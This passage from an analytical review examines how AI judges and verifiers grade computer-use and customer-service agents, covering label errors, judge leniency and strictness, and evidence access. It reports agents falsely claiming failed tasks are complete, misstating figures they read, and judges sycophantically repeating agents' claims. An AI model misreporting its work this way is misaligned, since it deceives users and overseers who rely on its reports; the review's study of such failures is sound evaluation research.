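| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 40.0% | 21.7% | 27.5% |

One might expect a generated script to behave like the hand-written checkers in AgentRewardBench, strict and rarely fooled. It doesn't. On OSWorld it accepts a quarter of the failures, almost as many as a judge that has seen one picture. The model writes the script without first looking at how the application stores its data, so the script can query the wrong place. Its advantage over the single-pass judge lies mostly in recall. (VeriCUA's own verifier, which inspects the application first and may abstain, accepts between 5% and 14% of failures.)

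### The strongest general models

Most of these judges run on models that newer ones have surpassed. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges, including several of the strongest of mid-2026. They collected 1,019 new attempts by agents from four model families on the web, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and 43% of the attempts succeeded. Every judge received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning.

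Three annotators labelled each attempt independently. If they didn't all agree on a verdict, two senior reviewers examined the attempt together and decided. The annotators had to count an answer as a failure if the agent didn't obtain or verify it in the environment, even if the answer was right. The judges' instructions contained the same rule.

OSReward-Hard, the subset that *VeriCUA* also used, consists of 284 of these attempts. Sun and colleagues drew them mostly from cases where the annotators had disagreed, checked them again, and deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%.

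| Judge | Full set: failures accepted | Full set: successes refused | Hard subset: failures accepted | Hard subset: successes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 3% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 99% | 1% |

Most of the 27 judges tend to be lenient. Across all of them, false successes outnumber false failures by three to one, and among the strongest by about two to one. GPT-5.2 is an exception, marking more than a quarter of the successes as failures on the full set and 70% on the hard subset.

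The full-set figures for Claude Opus 4.8 are the best single summary of how a strong model performed with one request per attempt. They are better than any in AgentRewardBench, but still not good enough for a hard benchmark. If 15% of attempts succeed, as in the running example, a judge that accepts 91% of successes and 11% of failures has a precision of about 59%.

Sun and colleagues chose the hard subset for its difficulty, so error rates on it don't estimate how judges do in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 105 errors on the full set, 86 of them on the 284 hard attempts and fewer than 20 on the other 735. The hard attempts also account for 60 of its roughly 64 false successes. The selection partly explains this concentration. Still, a strong judge's measured error rate depends mostly on attempts that trained people also disagreed about, so it matters a great deal whether those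 attempts are labeled correctly.

### What a few wrong labels do to an error rate

In the running example, 150 of the 1,000 attempts are true successes. A second, stricter judge would accept 80% of the successes, like the first, but only 2% of the failures, or 17 attempts.

Now suppose the people or scripts supplying the reference labels wrongly marked 30 of the successes as failures. The stricter judge accepts 80% of these too, or 24 attempts, and each now counts as a false success. Adding the 17 real false successes gives 41 out of 880 labelled failures, or 4.7%, which is more than twice the true rate. Only 3% of the labels are wrong, but they account for 24 of the 41 apparent errors.

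The opposite labelling mistake, marking failures as successes, raises the measured false-failure rate. If 50 of the failures are labelled "completed", there are 200 labelled successes. The stricter judge correctly rejects 49 of those 50 failures, but all 49 are counted as false failures.

| | Correct labels | 30 successes labelled as failures | 50 failures labelled as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
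| Stricter judge: failures accepted | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Stricter judge: successes refused | 20% | 20% | 39.5% |
| Original judge: failures accepted | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Original judge: successes refused | 20% | 20% | 35% |

(The table assumes that each judge treats a mislabelled attempt like any other of its true kind.)

When the labels miss some successes, the original judge's false positive rate barely changes, because the missed successes add only 24 apparent false successes to 170 real ones. Label errors therefore hardly matter for showing that a bad judge is lenient, but they matter a lot for telling a good judge from a very good one. When successes are rare, labelling failures as successes does more damage, because even a few such errors make up much of the small group of labelled successes.

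On OSWorld, the verifier in *VeriCUA* accepted 28 of the 201 attempts that the official scripts had failed, a false positive rate of 13.9%. According to the paper, about 18 of those 28 were finished tasks that the scripts had wrongly failed. If we count those 18 as successes, 10 false successes remain among 183 failures, or 5.5%. The single-pass judge had about 56 false successes on the same 201 attempts. Nobody reports how many of the 18 mislabelled attempts it accepted, but even if it accepted them all, its false positive rate would fall only from 28% to 21%.

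Using a judge as the reference causes the same trouble. Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier's verdicts to grade the judges that come with three benchmarks. On 276 attempts by a GPT-5 agent on Online-Mind2Web, the Universal Verifier refused about 142, and the native judge accepted 49% of those, or about 70. The paper reports this as a false positive rate of 0.49, but it measures only how often the native judge disagreed with the Universal Verifier's refusals, some of which may have been wrong. If the Universal Verifier refused 31% of real successes and accepted 8% of failures, as it did on the Browserbase set, then about 57 of the 142 refused attempts were successes, and most of the native judge's 70 apparent errors could be correct verdicts. The 57 is only an illustration, because the Universal Verifier's error rates may well differ for a stronger agent.

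### Scripts that fail finished work

The evidence fairly consistently shows that official scripts err towards false failures. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual audit of attempts by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised release of OSWorld. The auditors checked every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no false successes. Two annotators then read the attempts that the scripts had failed. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 in common. The paper attributes these errors to tasks that an agent can complete in several ways and tasks with ambiguous wording.

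The OSWorld run in *VeriCUA* had 361 attempts, one per task. In a run of that size, 34 wrong labels would be 9% of the total, and all of them would make the agent look worse and a judge look more lenient. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges on OSWorld attempts, among others. People inspected every desktop attempt in it by hand because the scripts can mislabel them.

Two papers disagree about why judges and scripts reach different verdicts on desktop tasks. Sun and colleagues compared judges with the scripts of existing benchmarks and found that even the best judges disagreed with about a quarter of the desktop verdicts, far more than on phones. They concede that the scripts are imperfect, but attribute the shortfall mainly to judges accepting failed attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* instead attributes its own verifier's low precision to the scripts. The 34 script errors suggest that both are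 partly right. If judges disagreed with a quarter of the verdicts in a run of 361 attempts, there would be about 90 disagreements, and the script errors could explain at most 38% of them. This estimate is rough because the agents and judges differ between the two papers, but script errors on that scale are too common to ignore, even though they leave most of the disagreements unexplained.

*VeriCUA* also audited labels on a larger collection of 814 recorded attempts from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. Its verifier reached a firm verdict that contradicted the official label on 81 of them. A second model, from a different family, judged those 81 from the instruction, the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the verifier on 51 (63%) and with the label on 20, and was unsure about 10. On OSWorld, it agreed with the verifier on 37 of 57. Another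 adjudicator, under the same rules, decided 51 cases and agreed with the verifier on 34 of them.

If the first adjudicator was right every time, at least 51 of the 814 labels (about 6%) are wrong. It may not have been, since it is also an AI judge and read the agent's own account, as the judges under test often do. The audit would also miss any attempt on which the verifier and the script made the same mistake. The 51 are a good list of labels for a person to check, but they are weaker evidence than the two human annotators provide.

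### Human labels that credit unfinished work

Expert labels also contain errors, though of a different kind from those in scripts. The two annotators in AgentRewardBench agreed on 89.3% of attempts. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78 if both marked about 42% of the attempts as successful, as the experts' published success rate for that agent suggests. If the annotators err independently and equally often, each is wrong on about 6% of attempts. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

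Rosset and colleagues' expert reviewed 30 attempts labelled as successes and rejected 8, which suggests that shared or uncorrected mistakes are common. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a spring mattress advertisement that showed a screenshot from a phone. An annotator checking quickly for a screenshot would pass the attempt.

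With 30 attempts, the 95% interval around 27% runs from about 14% to 44%. One person did the review, using Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, and some of the eight cases may reflect a difference between two reasonable standards. Nobody reviewed a matching sample of attempts labelled as failures, so the error rate in the other direction is unknown.

Even the low end of that interval would change how to interpret the main results of AgentRewardBench. If 27% of all labelled successes were really failures, a perfect judge would reject them all and get a measured recall of 73%, lower than ten of the twelve judges that Lù and colleagues tested. A judge's high recall on this benchmark would then come partly from accepting the same failed attempts that the annotators accepted.

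The checkers' false failure rate could also be lower than it appears. Out of every 100 labelled successes, they accepted 56. If 27 of the 100 were really failures, the best case for the checkers is that they rejected all 27. They would then have accepted 56 of 73 true successes, and their false failure rate would be 23% instead of 44%. If they were as likely to accept a mislabelled attempt as a real success, the rate would stay at 44%. Scripts that require an exact answer do reject good work, as the Acadia example showed, but how often they do so is less certain than the published recall suggests.

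### Labels revised after reading the judge's reasoning

Annotators labeled the Browserbase set in two stages. In the first, they saw only the task, the attempt and the Universal Verifier's list of criteria. In the second, they also saw the verifier's scores and verdict, and the published error rates use the labels from this stage. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts between the two stages. Of the 34 changes, 31 went from success to failure after the verifier pointed out a problem, two went from failure to success, agreeing with the verifier, and one moved away from the verifier's view.

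Rosset and colleagues report the Universal Verifier's agreement with both versions of the labels, and readers can calculate the four counts from the rates.

| | Before seeing the judge's reasoning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled successes | 29 | 17 |
| Successes the judge accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Failures the judge accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Successes the judge refused | 18 (62%) | 6 (35%) |
| Kappa between judge and labels | 0.39 | 0.63 |

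(These counts describe one set of verdicts, while the 31% and 8% given earlier are averages over three runs.)

The judge's verdicts are the same in both columns, but some of the annotators' labels changed after they saw its reasoning. The judge accepted 15 attempts, and the annotators endorsed 11 of them both times. Of its 18 false failures, 12 disappeared when the annotators withdrew the label "completed". The claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other also depends on the second column. Before the annotators saw the judge's reasoning, their kappa was 0.57 with each other and 0.39 with the judge.

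Rosset and colleagues interpret the changes as corrections, and some clearly were. One annotator described a task that asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The annotator passed the agent because it had set the filters properly, but the judge flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results. Anyone can check that, so the changed label is better than the original.

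Another of the annotator's examples is less clear. An agent had listed services offered at several UPS locations, and the annotator accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services. The judge then objected that none of them appeared in any screenshot. A user might still be satisfied if the list was correct, but the judge persuaded the annotator to adopt a stricter rule about evidence, and the annotator reported becoming more cautious in general. The annotator's agreement is therefore not an independent opinion on whether the task was done.

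The procedure also pushes labels toward failure, because the Universal Verifier rejects most attempts and the annotators therefore read mostly reasons for failing them. Rosset and colleagues had no comparison group that reviewed the attempts again without the judge's reasoning, or that read equally fluent reasoning for the opposite verdict. Without one, we can't distinguish annotators' mistakes that the judge exposed from cases where they deferred to it. Even the first-stage labels aren't entirely independent of the judge, since the annotators could see its criteria.

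The annotators revised their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's criteria and verdicts but not the competing judges' verdicts, and the revisions count against those judges. If WebVoyager's judge accepted an attempt that the annotators later changed to a failure, that attempt becomes one of its false successes. The effect is modest. Even if it had accepted all 12 relabelled attempts, its false positive rate would have been about 53% with the first labels instead of 60%. The revision therefore doesn't explain its leniency or the Universal Verifier's low false positive rate, which is 4% or 5% on this set of verdicts with either set of labels. The share of finished work that the Universal Verifier rejects is less certain. It could be about a third or closer to two thirds, and settling it would take new annotators who see neither its criteria nor its verdicts.

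## Why judges credit unfinished work and refuse finished work

Judges rarely see everything that happened in an attempt. The simple judges in AgentRewardBench, for example, read the agent's reasoning and action at every step but see only the final state of the page. For earlier states, they depend on the agent's own description, which is often wrong.

Lù and colleagues found four common causes of false successes in the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge. The judge adopted the agent's misreading of the screen, accepted its claim to have finished, missed a detail of the request, or overlooked the agent's misuse of a final action. They illustrate each cause with an attempt but give no counts, so their analysis doesn't show which is most frequent.

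### Relying on the agent's account

One user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column of a shop's listing. The agent opened the second item in the first row, an energy drink, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the right one. A judge without the screenshots could not check this claim, and repeated it when passing the attempt.

In one office task, the user wanted the agent to filter a search by a unique ID. After several failed tries, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was in place. The judge then wrote in its reasoning that the agent had applied the filter. Lù and colleagues connect this error with sycophancy, the known tendency of language models to agree with what they are told.

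The agent can also misreport what it read. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to look up how well an image-captioning model performs. It answered that the model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. Their Universal Verifier caught the discrepancy by comparing the answer with the screenshot, which a judge that read only the answer could not have done. On Online-Mind2Web, the verifier counted about 0.9 contradicted or invented claims per attempt by the small agent Fara-7B and about 0.4 per attempt by a GPT-5 agent.

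A judge can fit its standard to what the agent did. Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote the criteria for a task and scored the attempt in a single request, and they tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. The verifier now writes the criteria before it sees the attempt.

### Work that stops just short

In the cereal case from AgentRewardBench, the agent stopped at the cart, and the judge had all the evidence it needed to see that. The agent's last message mentioned only finding the product, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it.

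Judges can also overlook an agent's misuse of its final action. A user asked for the driving time between an animal shelter and a park in Pittsburgh. The agent displayed the time on the screen, but then reported the task as unfeasible instead of answering. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was visible and passed the attempt, although the user never received the answer.

People make this mistake too. An annotator hired by Rosset and colleagues described initially giving too much credit to attempts that looked mostly correct. In one, the agent found the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps and extracted their names, but never gave the user the list. In another, it filtered for weekly house cleaning on one platform, then recommended a cleaner from a different source without confirming that this cleaner came weekly.

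Sometimes the final screen can't show whether the work is done. *VeriCUA* gives the example of a document that looks the same on screen whether or not the agent has saved its edits, so a judge needs to read the file to find out. In other cases the evidence appears well before the final screen. One phone agent had to choose a park, and a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one it chose. Two of the three comparison judges passed the attempt. None of them reads more than eight screenshots per recording, so they may not have seen that map.

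Unrequested side effects are also hard to catch. A user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent also put the sensor in the cart. Rosset and colleagues point out that criteria written from the request alone can't list everything else an agent might do. A judge can check every criterion and still miss the sensor in the cart.

Asking the judge directly about side effects doesn't solve this. Lù and colleagues tried it, and their published rates imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test attempts. The GPT-4o judge that read the page text flagged 66 of those 72, but it also flagged nearly 800 other attempts. Its precision was 7.7%, hardly better than the 6.5% it would get by flagging every attempt.

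Evaluators also disagree about whether a side effect makes an attempt a failure. AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success, while Rosset and colleagues say they almost always make the outcome a failure. A judge that follows one convention will therefore appear to make errors on attempts labelled under the other.

### How often agents claim success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents tell the user that a failed task is complete. The paper calls such a claim "false success", but it becomes a judge's false success only if a judge accepts it.

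The main data are 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark, by agents from eight model families. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through software tools, and a program then compares the final records with the correct ones. The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures by matching the agent's closing message against lists of phrases. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "you're all set" marked a false claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous.

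| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False claim | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 (36%) | 753 (44%) | 361 (21%) |

The paper reports the airline and retail figures inconsistently. This breakdown gives 45% and 47%, the results section and the abstract that Advani published with the ICML conference give 45–48%, and the introduction gives 44–52%. Rounding could explain the difference between the first two, but not the wider range. The counts give a combined rate of 47%, since only 15 of the 616 false claims came from telecom and the other 601 were among the 1,288 airline and retail failures. Those 601 false claims also make up about 10% of all airline and retail attempts.

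In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, which may discourage the agent from claiming a repair that didn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one such domain, and it also differs from the rest in other ways.

A human check of 200 failures, half from each of the two clear groups, matched the phrase lists on 91.5% (a kappa of 0.86). But the lists test only what the agent wrote. An agent that refunded the wrong item would also write that the refund "has been processed", and the method would count this as a false claim. So some of the 616 are probably accurate reports of the wrong work. These are just as hard for a judge to grade, because the attempt failed but the closing message sounds like success.

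The share of failures with a false claim also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it acts, but Advani found that it tended to generate arguments that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

A second dataset doesn't need the phrase lists, because its coding agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. It comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for shopping, music and payments. Two of the four agent designs never recorded a failure, so Advani excluded them. The other two recorded "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of those runs (71%) failed the benchmark's tests. The agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate may not hold for current agents.

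### How judges handle false claims

Advani then tested five language models as judges on a sample of roughly 95 false claims, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures from tau2-bench. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve for telling false claims from true successes, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Full record | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed | Full record and task specification |
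|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No judge exceeded 0.65. Two other prompts, one with a checklist and one telling the judge to go through the conversation turn by turn, did no better. Each score is based on about 200 attempts, so the sampling error is around 0.04 and most of the scores are hard to distinguish from chance. The scores apply only to failures that the agent presented as successes, which are harder to judge than failures in general. Advani also didn't test the stronger models of 2026, which did much better than GPT-4o on the attempts that Sun and colleagues collected.

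Advani blames the agents' confident closing messages. Three of the judges rated attempts with such wording 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than attempts where the agent admitted failure. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because an admission of failure is a good reason to give a low rating. Removing the closing message is a better test, because the judges should improve a lot if it is the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.576 to 0.640, and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Even with every agent message removed, the judges did little better than chance. Confident wording probably misleads them somewhat, but they also have trouble telling from the tool records whether the agent made the right changes.

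The task specification, which lists the expected actions, should help with that. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the full record, adding the specification raised its score from 0.576 to 0.632, a small gain that is within sampling error. The paper concludes that the specification doesn't help, because it compares the 0.632 with the model's best score of 0.640. That comparison hides the gain, since the 0.640 comes from records without the closing message.

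The AppWorld test of judges is weaker evidence because it compares 100 false claims with 100 honest failures and includes no successes. A perfect judge would confidently reject all 200 and score 0.5, so the best score of 0.537 doesn't show that the judges were bad at detecting completion.

The tau2-bench records do contain useful clues. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company could review only 10% of its attempts by hand, using the classifier to choose them would catch 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% using the best judge. Part of this advantage could come from learning the phrases that defined the labels, although removing the closing message barely lowered the classifier's score. But the classifier depends heavily on the vocabulary of one business, and it scored below 0.70 when trained on airline attempts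 and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

### Claims and observed evidence

*VeriCUA*'s software labels each piece of evidence as "attested" or "asserted". Attested evidence is an observation of the result, such as a file's contents, a database query or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed, such as its completion message or a screenshot from before an action, which shows only what the agent was about to do. The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't conclude from it alone that the agent met a requirement. For instance, if an agent reports that it saved a note, the verifier has to find the note.

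*VeriCUA* tests this on attempts where the agent reported completion but the benchmark's official script marked the task as failed. Its verifier rejected about 80% of these reports across phone, desktop and scientific software, more than either of its two baselines in each environment. The OSWorld audits found that official scripts wrongly fail some finished tasks, so a few of the reports the verifier accepted were probably true. But the 80% may include abstentions, which would overstate how many reports the verifier rejected.

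The result doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Neither baseline reads the agent's reasoning, so neither could have believed the agent's account of its steps, yet both accepted more of the false reports than the verifier did. On ScienceBoard, the generated script rarely rejected a false report. A judge that ignores what the agent says can still credit unfinished work, because the screen looks finished or the script checks the wrong place. Wider access to the machine probably helped the verifier at least as much as distrusting claims did.

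### Why judges refuse finished work

Many false failures occur because the judge adds a requirement that the user never stated. Rosset and colleagues describe a request to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of their verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three added criteria, it would have scored 5 of 6, or 83%, which is above the team's 80% threshold for a pass.

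A judge can also penalise one mistake several times. Suppose one criterion requires the agent to identify the right neighbourhood and the next requires it to search for hotels there. An agent that gets the neighbourhood wrong loses points on both, even if it searched properly. The attempt may deserve to fail anyway if the user ends up with a hotel in the wrong place, but the repeated penalty causes a false failure when the mistake is harmless. When a shopping agent wrote the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron", the Universal Verifier deducted a point. If it had repeated that deduction under the criteria for finding and ordering the product, it could have failed a correct purchase over a spelling mistake.

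Strictness about small points can have the same effect without double counting. The Universal Verifier used to fail attempts because the agent had assumed, without proof, that most Coursera courses are free to audit, or had not distinguished an apartment from a rental unit. Rosset and colleagues report that a later instruction to overlook harmless imprecision, such as approximate walking times, corrected more than ten false failures.

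Purchases are especially hard to grade because evaluators disagree about where the agent should stop. Under the Universal Verifier's criteria, an agent asked to find a recommended face wash and "buy it on Amazon" should proceed to the point of payment and stop there. In the cereal task, also a request to buy, Lù and colleagues counted an attempt that stopped at the cart as a failure. The two attempts didn't stop at exactly the same stage, but a judge that always requires a completed payment would wrongly fail the first agent, and one that always accepts a full cart would wrongly pass the second.

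Missing screenshots can hide a success as well as a failure. The face wash attempt has 14 screenshots, numbered from 0. The best evidence for the magazine's recommendation is in number 9, and the last four have no bearing on it. A judge that keeps only the last three would see a product on Amazon and no sign of where the recommendation came from. If it gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, it will pass this attempt, but it will also wrongly pass one where the agent made up the recommendation. If it demands proof, it will reject both, wrongly failing this one.

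Agents also reach the right result by routes that the judge didn't expect. Rosset and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent runs into an obstacle on one site and gets the correct result from another. They assume that someone who asks for a table through Resy mainly wants the table, and would accept a booking through OpenTable. A judge that treats the named site as essential would refuse to credit that booking. But Rosset and colleagues also list silently switching sources as an agent error, so they draw the line case by case. Similarly, the *VeriCUA* verifier must not require a requested photo to be in one particular folder.

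Rule-based checkers, such as the one that accepted only the bare name "Acadia National Park", are the most literal judges. Lù and colleagues found that how often these checkers reject finished work varies greatly between benchmarks. The checkers passed 34 of the 37 labelled successes on the short office tasks of WorkArena, but only 20 of 52 on the longer tasks of WorkArena++ and 1 of 8 on AssistantBench. One likely reason is that longer tasks have more conditions to check, and a single harmless mismatch fails the whole attempt.

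### Why asking the same judge again rarely helps

If a judge's errors were random, running it several times and taking the majority verdict would remove many of them. The judge in the running example accepts 170 of 850 failed attempts, or 20%. If each run had an independent 20% chance of accepting each failed attempt, a majority vote over three runs would accept about 10%, or 88. But if the judge accepts the same 170 failed attempts in every run, the majority vote would still accept all 170.

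Most of the causes described above stay the same from one run to the next. The judge reads the same mistaken claim by the agent, lacks the same screenshot and applies the same convention about purchases. Published results on two sets of attempts suggest that it also accepts largely the same failed attempts each time. Rosset and colleagues ran the WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o three times on the 106 Browserbase attempts. The share of failures it accepted had a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. If it had decided each of the 89 failures by tossing a weighted coin, the standard deviation would have been about five points. On the in-house set it was again one point, where coin tosses would give more than six. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

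*VeriCUA* tested whether running a judge repeatedly makes it more accurate. Running the single-call judge TRM ten times raised its accuracy by only 1.1 points on OSReward-Hard, or about three more attempts graded correctly, and by 1.3 points on the full OSReward set.

The Universal Verifier's false failures are less stable. Its results on the Browserbase successes have a standard deviation of seven points between runs, closer to the roughly eleven points that coin tosses would give. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of the variation between runs to the model writing new criteria each time. If one list includes an invented requirement and the next doesn't, the verifier may refuse an attempt in one run and accept it in the next.

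## How the judge's model, evidence and instructions shift the balance of errors

Running the same judge again leaves most of its errors in place, so developers who want fewer errors give it a newer model, more evidence or different instructions. These changes may only trade one kind of error for the other. Suppose the judge in the running example becomes stricter and accepts 70% of the successes and 10% of the failures, instead of 80% and 20%. Over 1,000 attempts, it makes 85 fewer false successes and 15 more false failures, and Youden's J (recall minus the false positive rate) stays at 0.60. If it accepted 10% of the failures and still 80% of the successes, J would rise to 0.70. That would be an improvement, because it would make fewer false successes without making more false failures.

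J is harder to interpret when the two error rates move in opposite directions. A judge that accepts everything or refuses everything has a J of zero. A very lenient judge can therefore raise its J just by becoming stricter, even if it is no better at telling successes from failures. A fall in both error rates is stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in J alone.

### Newer models

Rosset and colleagues ran two existing judges, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge, on GPT-5.2 while keeping their prompts and selection of screenshots the same. The WebVoyager judge had previously used GPT-4o, and WebJudge had used o4-mini.

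| Judge and labelled set | Failures accepted | Successes refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, in-house | 45% → 10% | 24% → 44% | 0.31 → 0.46 |
| WebVoyager, Browserbase | 60% → 28% | 12% → 18% | 0.28 → 0.54 |
| WebJudge, in-house | 22% → 7% | 33% → 57% | 0.45 → 0.36 |
| WebJudge, Browserbase | 40% → 26% | 12% → 29% | 0.48 → 0.45 |

Every swap made the judge stricter. The WebVoyager judge's J rose on both sets. Each rise has a sampling error of 0.10 or more, so neither is conclusive alone, but chance is less likely to explain both. WebJudge's J fell on both sets, by amounts that sampling error could easily explain, so its swap seems to have traded false successes for false failures.

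A developer selecting training examples might still want the stricter WebJudge. With its in-house error rates and the running example's base rate of 15%, the new model would raise precision from 35% to 52%, because it removes about two-thirds of the false successes and about one-third of the true successes.

The two judges may have responded differently because the WebVoyager judge shows the model the agent's final answer but not its list of actions, while WebJudge shows the actions but not the answer. A strict model may mark a request for information as failed if it can't see that the user received an answer. This is a guess, since the experiment changed only the model.

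Rosset and colleagues conclude that their Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not from GPT-5.2. The in-house results support this conclusion. When all three judges use the same model, the Universal Verifier accepts fewer failures and rejects fewer successes than the other two. The Browserbase results are less clear. On that dataset, the Universal Verifier accepts 8% of failures, compared with 28% for the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2, but rejects 31% of successes, compared with 18%. Its J is only 0.07 higher, measured against labels that annotators had revised after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

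A stronger model brings a clearer gain. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 model configurations as judges of about 1,300 attempts at VisualWebArena and OSWorld tasks. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripts, after the researchers had corrected mistakes in the VisualWebArena scripts. GPT-4.1 mini accepted 60% of the failures and rejected 4% of the successes, for a J of 0.36. GPT-5 accepted 22% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes, for a J of 0.64.

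Switching between two strong models can reduce one type of error while increasing the other by a similar amount. *VeriCUA* reports accuracy and balanced accuracy for a judge that makes one request per attempt, running on Gemini 3 Flash and on the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge graded the 1,019 attempts that Sun and colleagues collected, and readers can calculate both error rates from these figures and the known share of successes. Flash accepts about 20% of the failures and rejects 3% of the successes, while Pro accepts about 14% and rejects 10%. Both have a J of 0.76. On the hard subset, Pro accepts fewer failures than Flash (38% compared with 55%) but rejects more successes (38% compared with 14%), and J falls from 0.30 with Flash to 0.23 with Pro.

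### What the judge can see

Lù and colleagues tested their GPT-4o mini judge with a screenshot of an attempt's final page, with the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its elements, like the one a screen reader uses), with both, and with neither.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted (approx.) | J (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% | 0.62 |
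| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 18% | 0.63 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 18% | 0.56 |

(The last two columns assume the 27% base rate of the whole collection.)

The accessibility tree makes the judge more lenient than the screenshot does. Precision is higher with the screenshot, and J is slightly higher with the tree. The tree also raised recall by 3 to 5 points and J by 0.03 or 0.04 in the three other models that Lù and colleagues ran with each input. Two of them lost a little precision with the tree, but GPT-4o's precision was 69.8% with the tree and 68.1% with the screenshot, so for GPT-4o the tree looks like a small improvement rather than a trade-off. Giving GPT-4o mini both inputs didn't combine their strengths, as its error rates were between those for each input alone.

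The most surprising result is in the last row, where a judge given only the agent's account of what happened, without the page, accepted about as many failures as one given everything. Access to the page helped this judge recognise finished work much more than it helped it catch unfinished work.

A different kind of evidence can help a judge a lot, even when more of the same kind may add little. *VeriCUA*'s verifier can inspect a phone after the agent has finished, either through the screen alone or through the screen and code that reads stored files and databases. On AndroidWorld tasks, code access raised the verifier's recall from 57.6% to 87.9%. Each version accepted 3 of the 41 failures, so J rose from 0.50 to 0.81.

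The paper counts an abstention as a refusal. Its published rates are detailed enough to separate the two.

| Verifier's decision | Successes, screen only | Successes, screen and code | Failures, screen only | Failures, screen and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 19 | 29 | 3 | 3 |
| Not completed | 1 | 0 | 10 | 29 |
| Abstained | 13 | 4 | 28 | 9 |

When the verifier could see only the screen, it wrongly failed one of the 33 successes and abstained on 13. Code access mostly turned abstentions into correct verdicts. Every correct verdict added by the code checks relied on a file or an app's stored data. But the verifier can read every data store that AndroidWorld's official scripts read to produce the reference labels. If a script checks the wrong data, a verifier that checks the same data will make the same mistake and still be counted as correct.

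On recorded WebArena attempts, where nobody can inspect the machine afterwards, extra evidence made less difference. With screenshots alone, the verifier settled 33% of attempts from its own findings and fell back on a quick initial judgment for the rest. Adding accessibility trees raised this share to 75%, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%. With trees alone, the verifier settled 85% of attempts, but its accuracy dropped to 76.7%.

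The way a judge reviews its evidence can matter as much as the amount of evidence it has. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier judge designs on 1,409 attempts, about half of them successful according to the benchmarks' scripts. One design shows the model the last two screenshots together. The other has the model judge each screen state in turn and accepts the attempt as soon as the model approves one.

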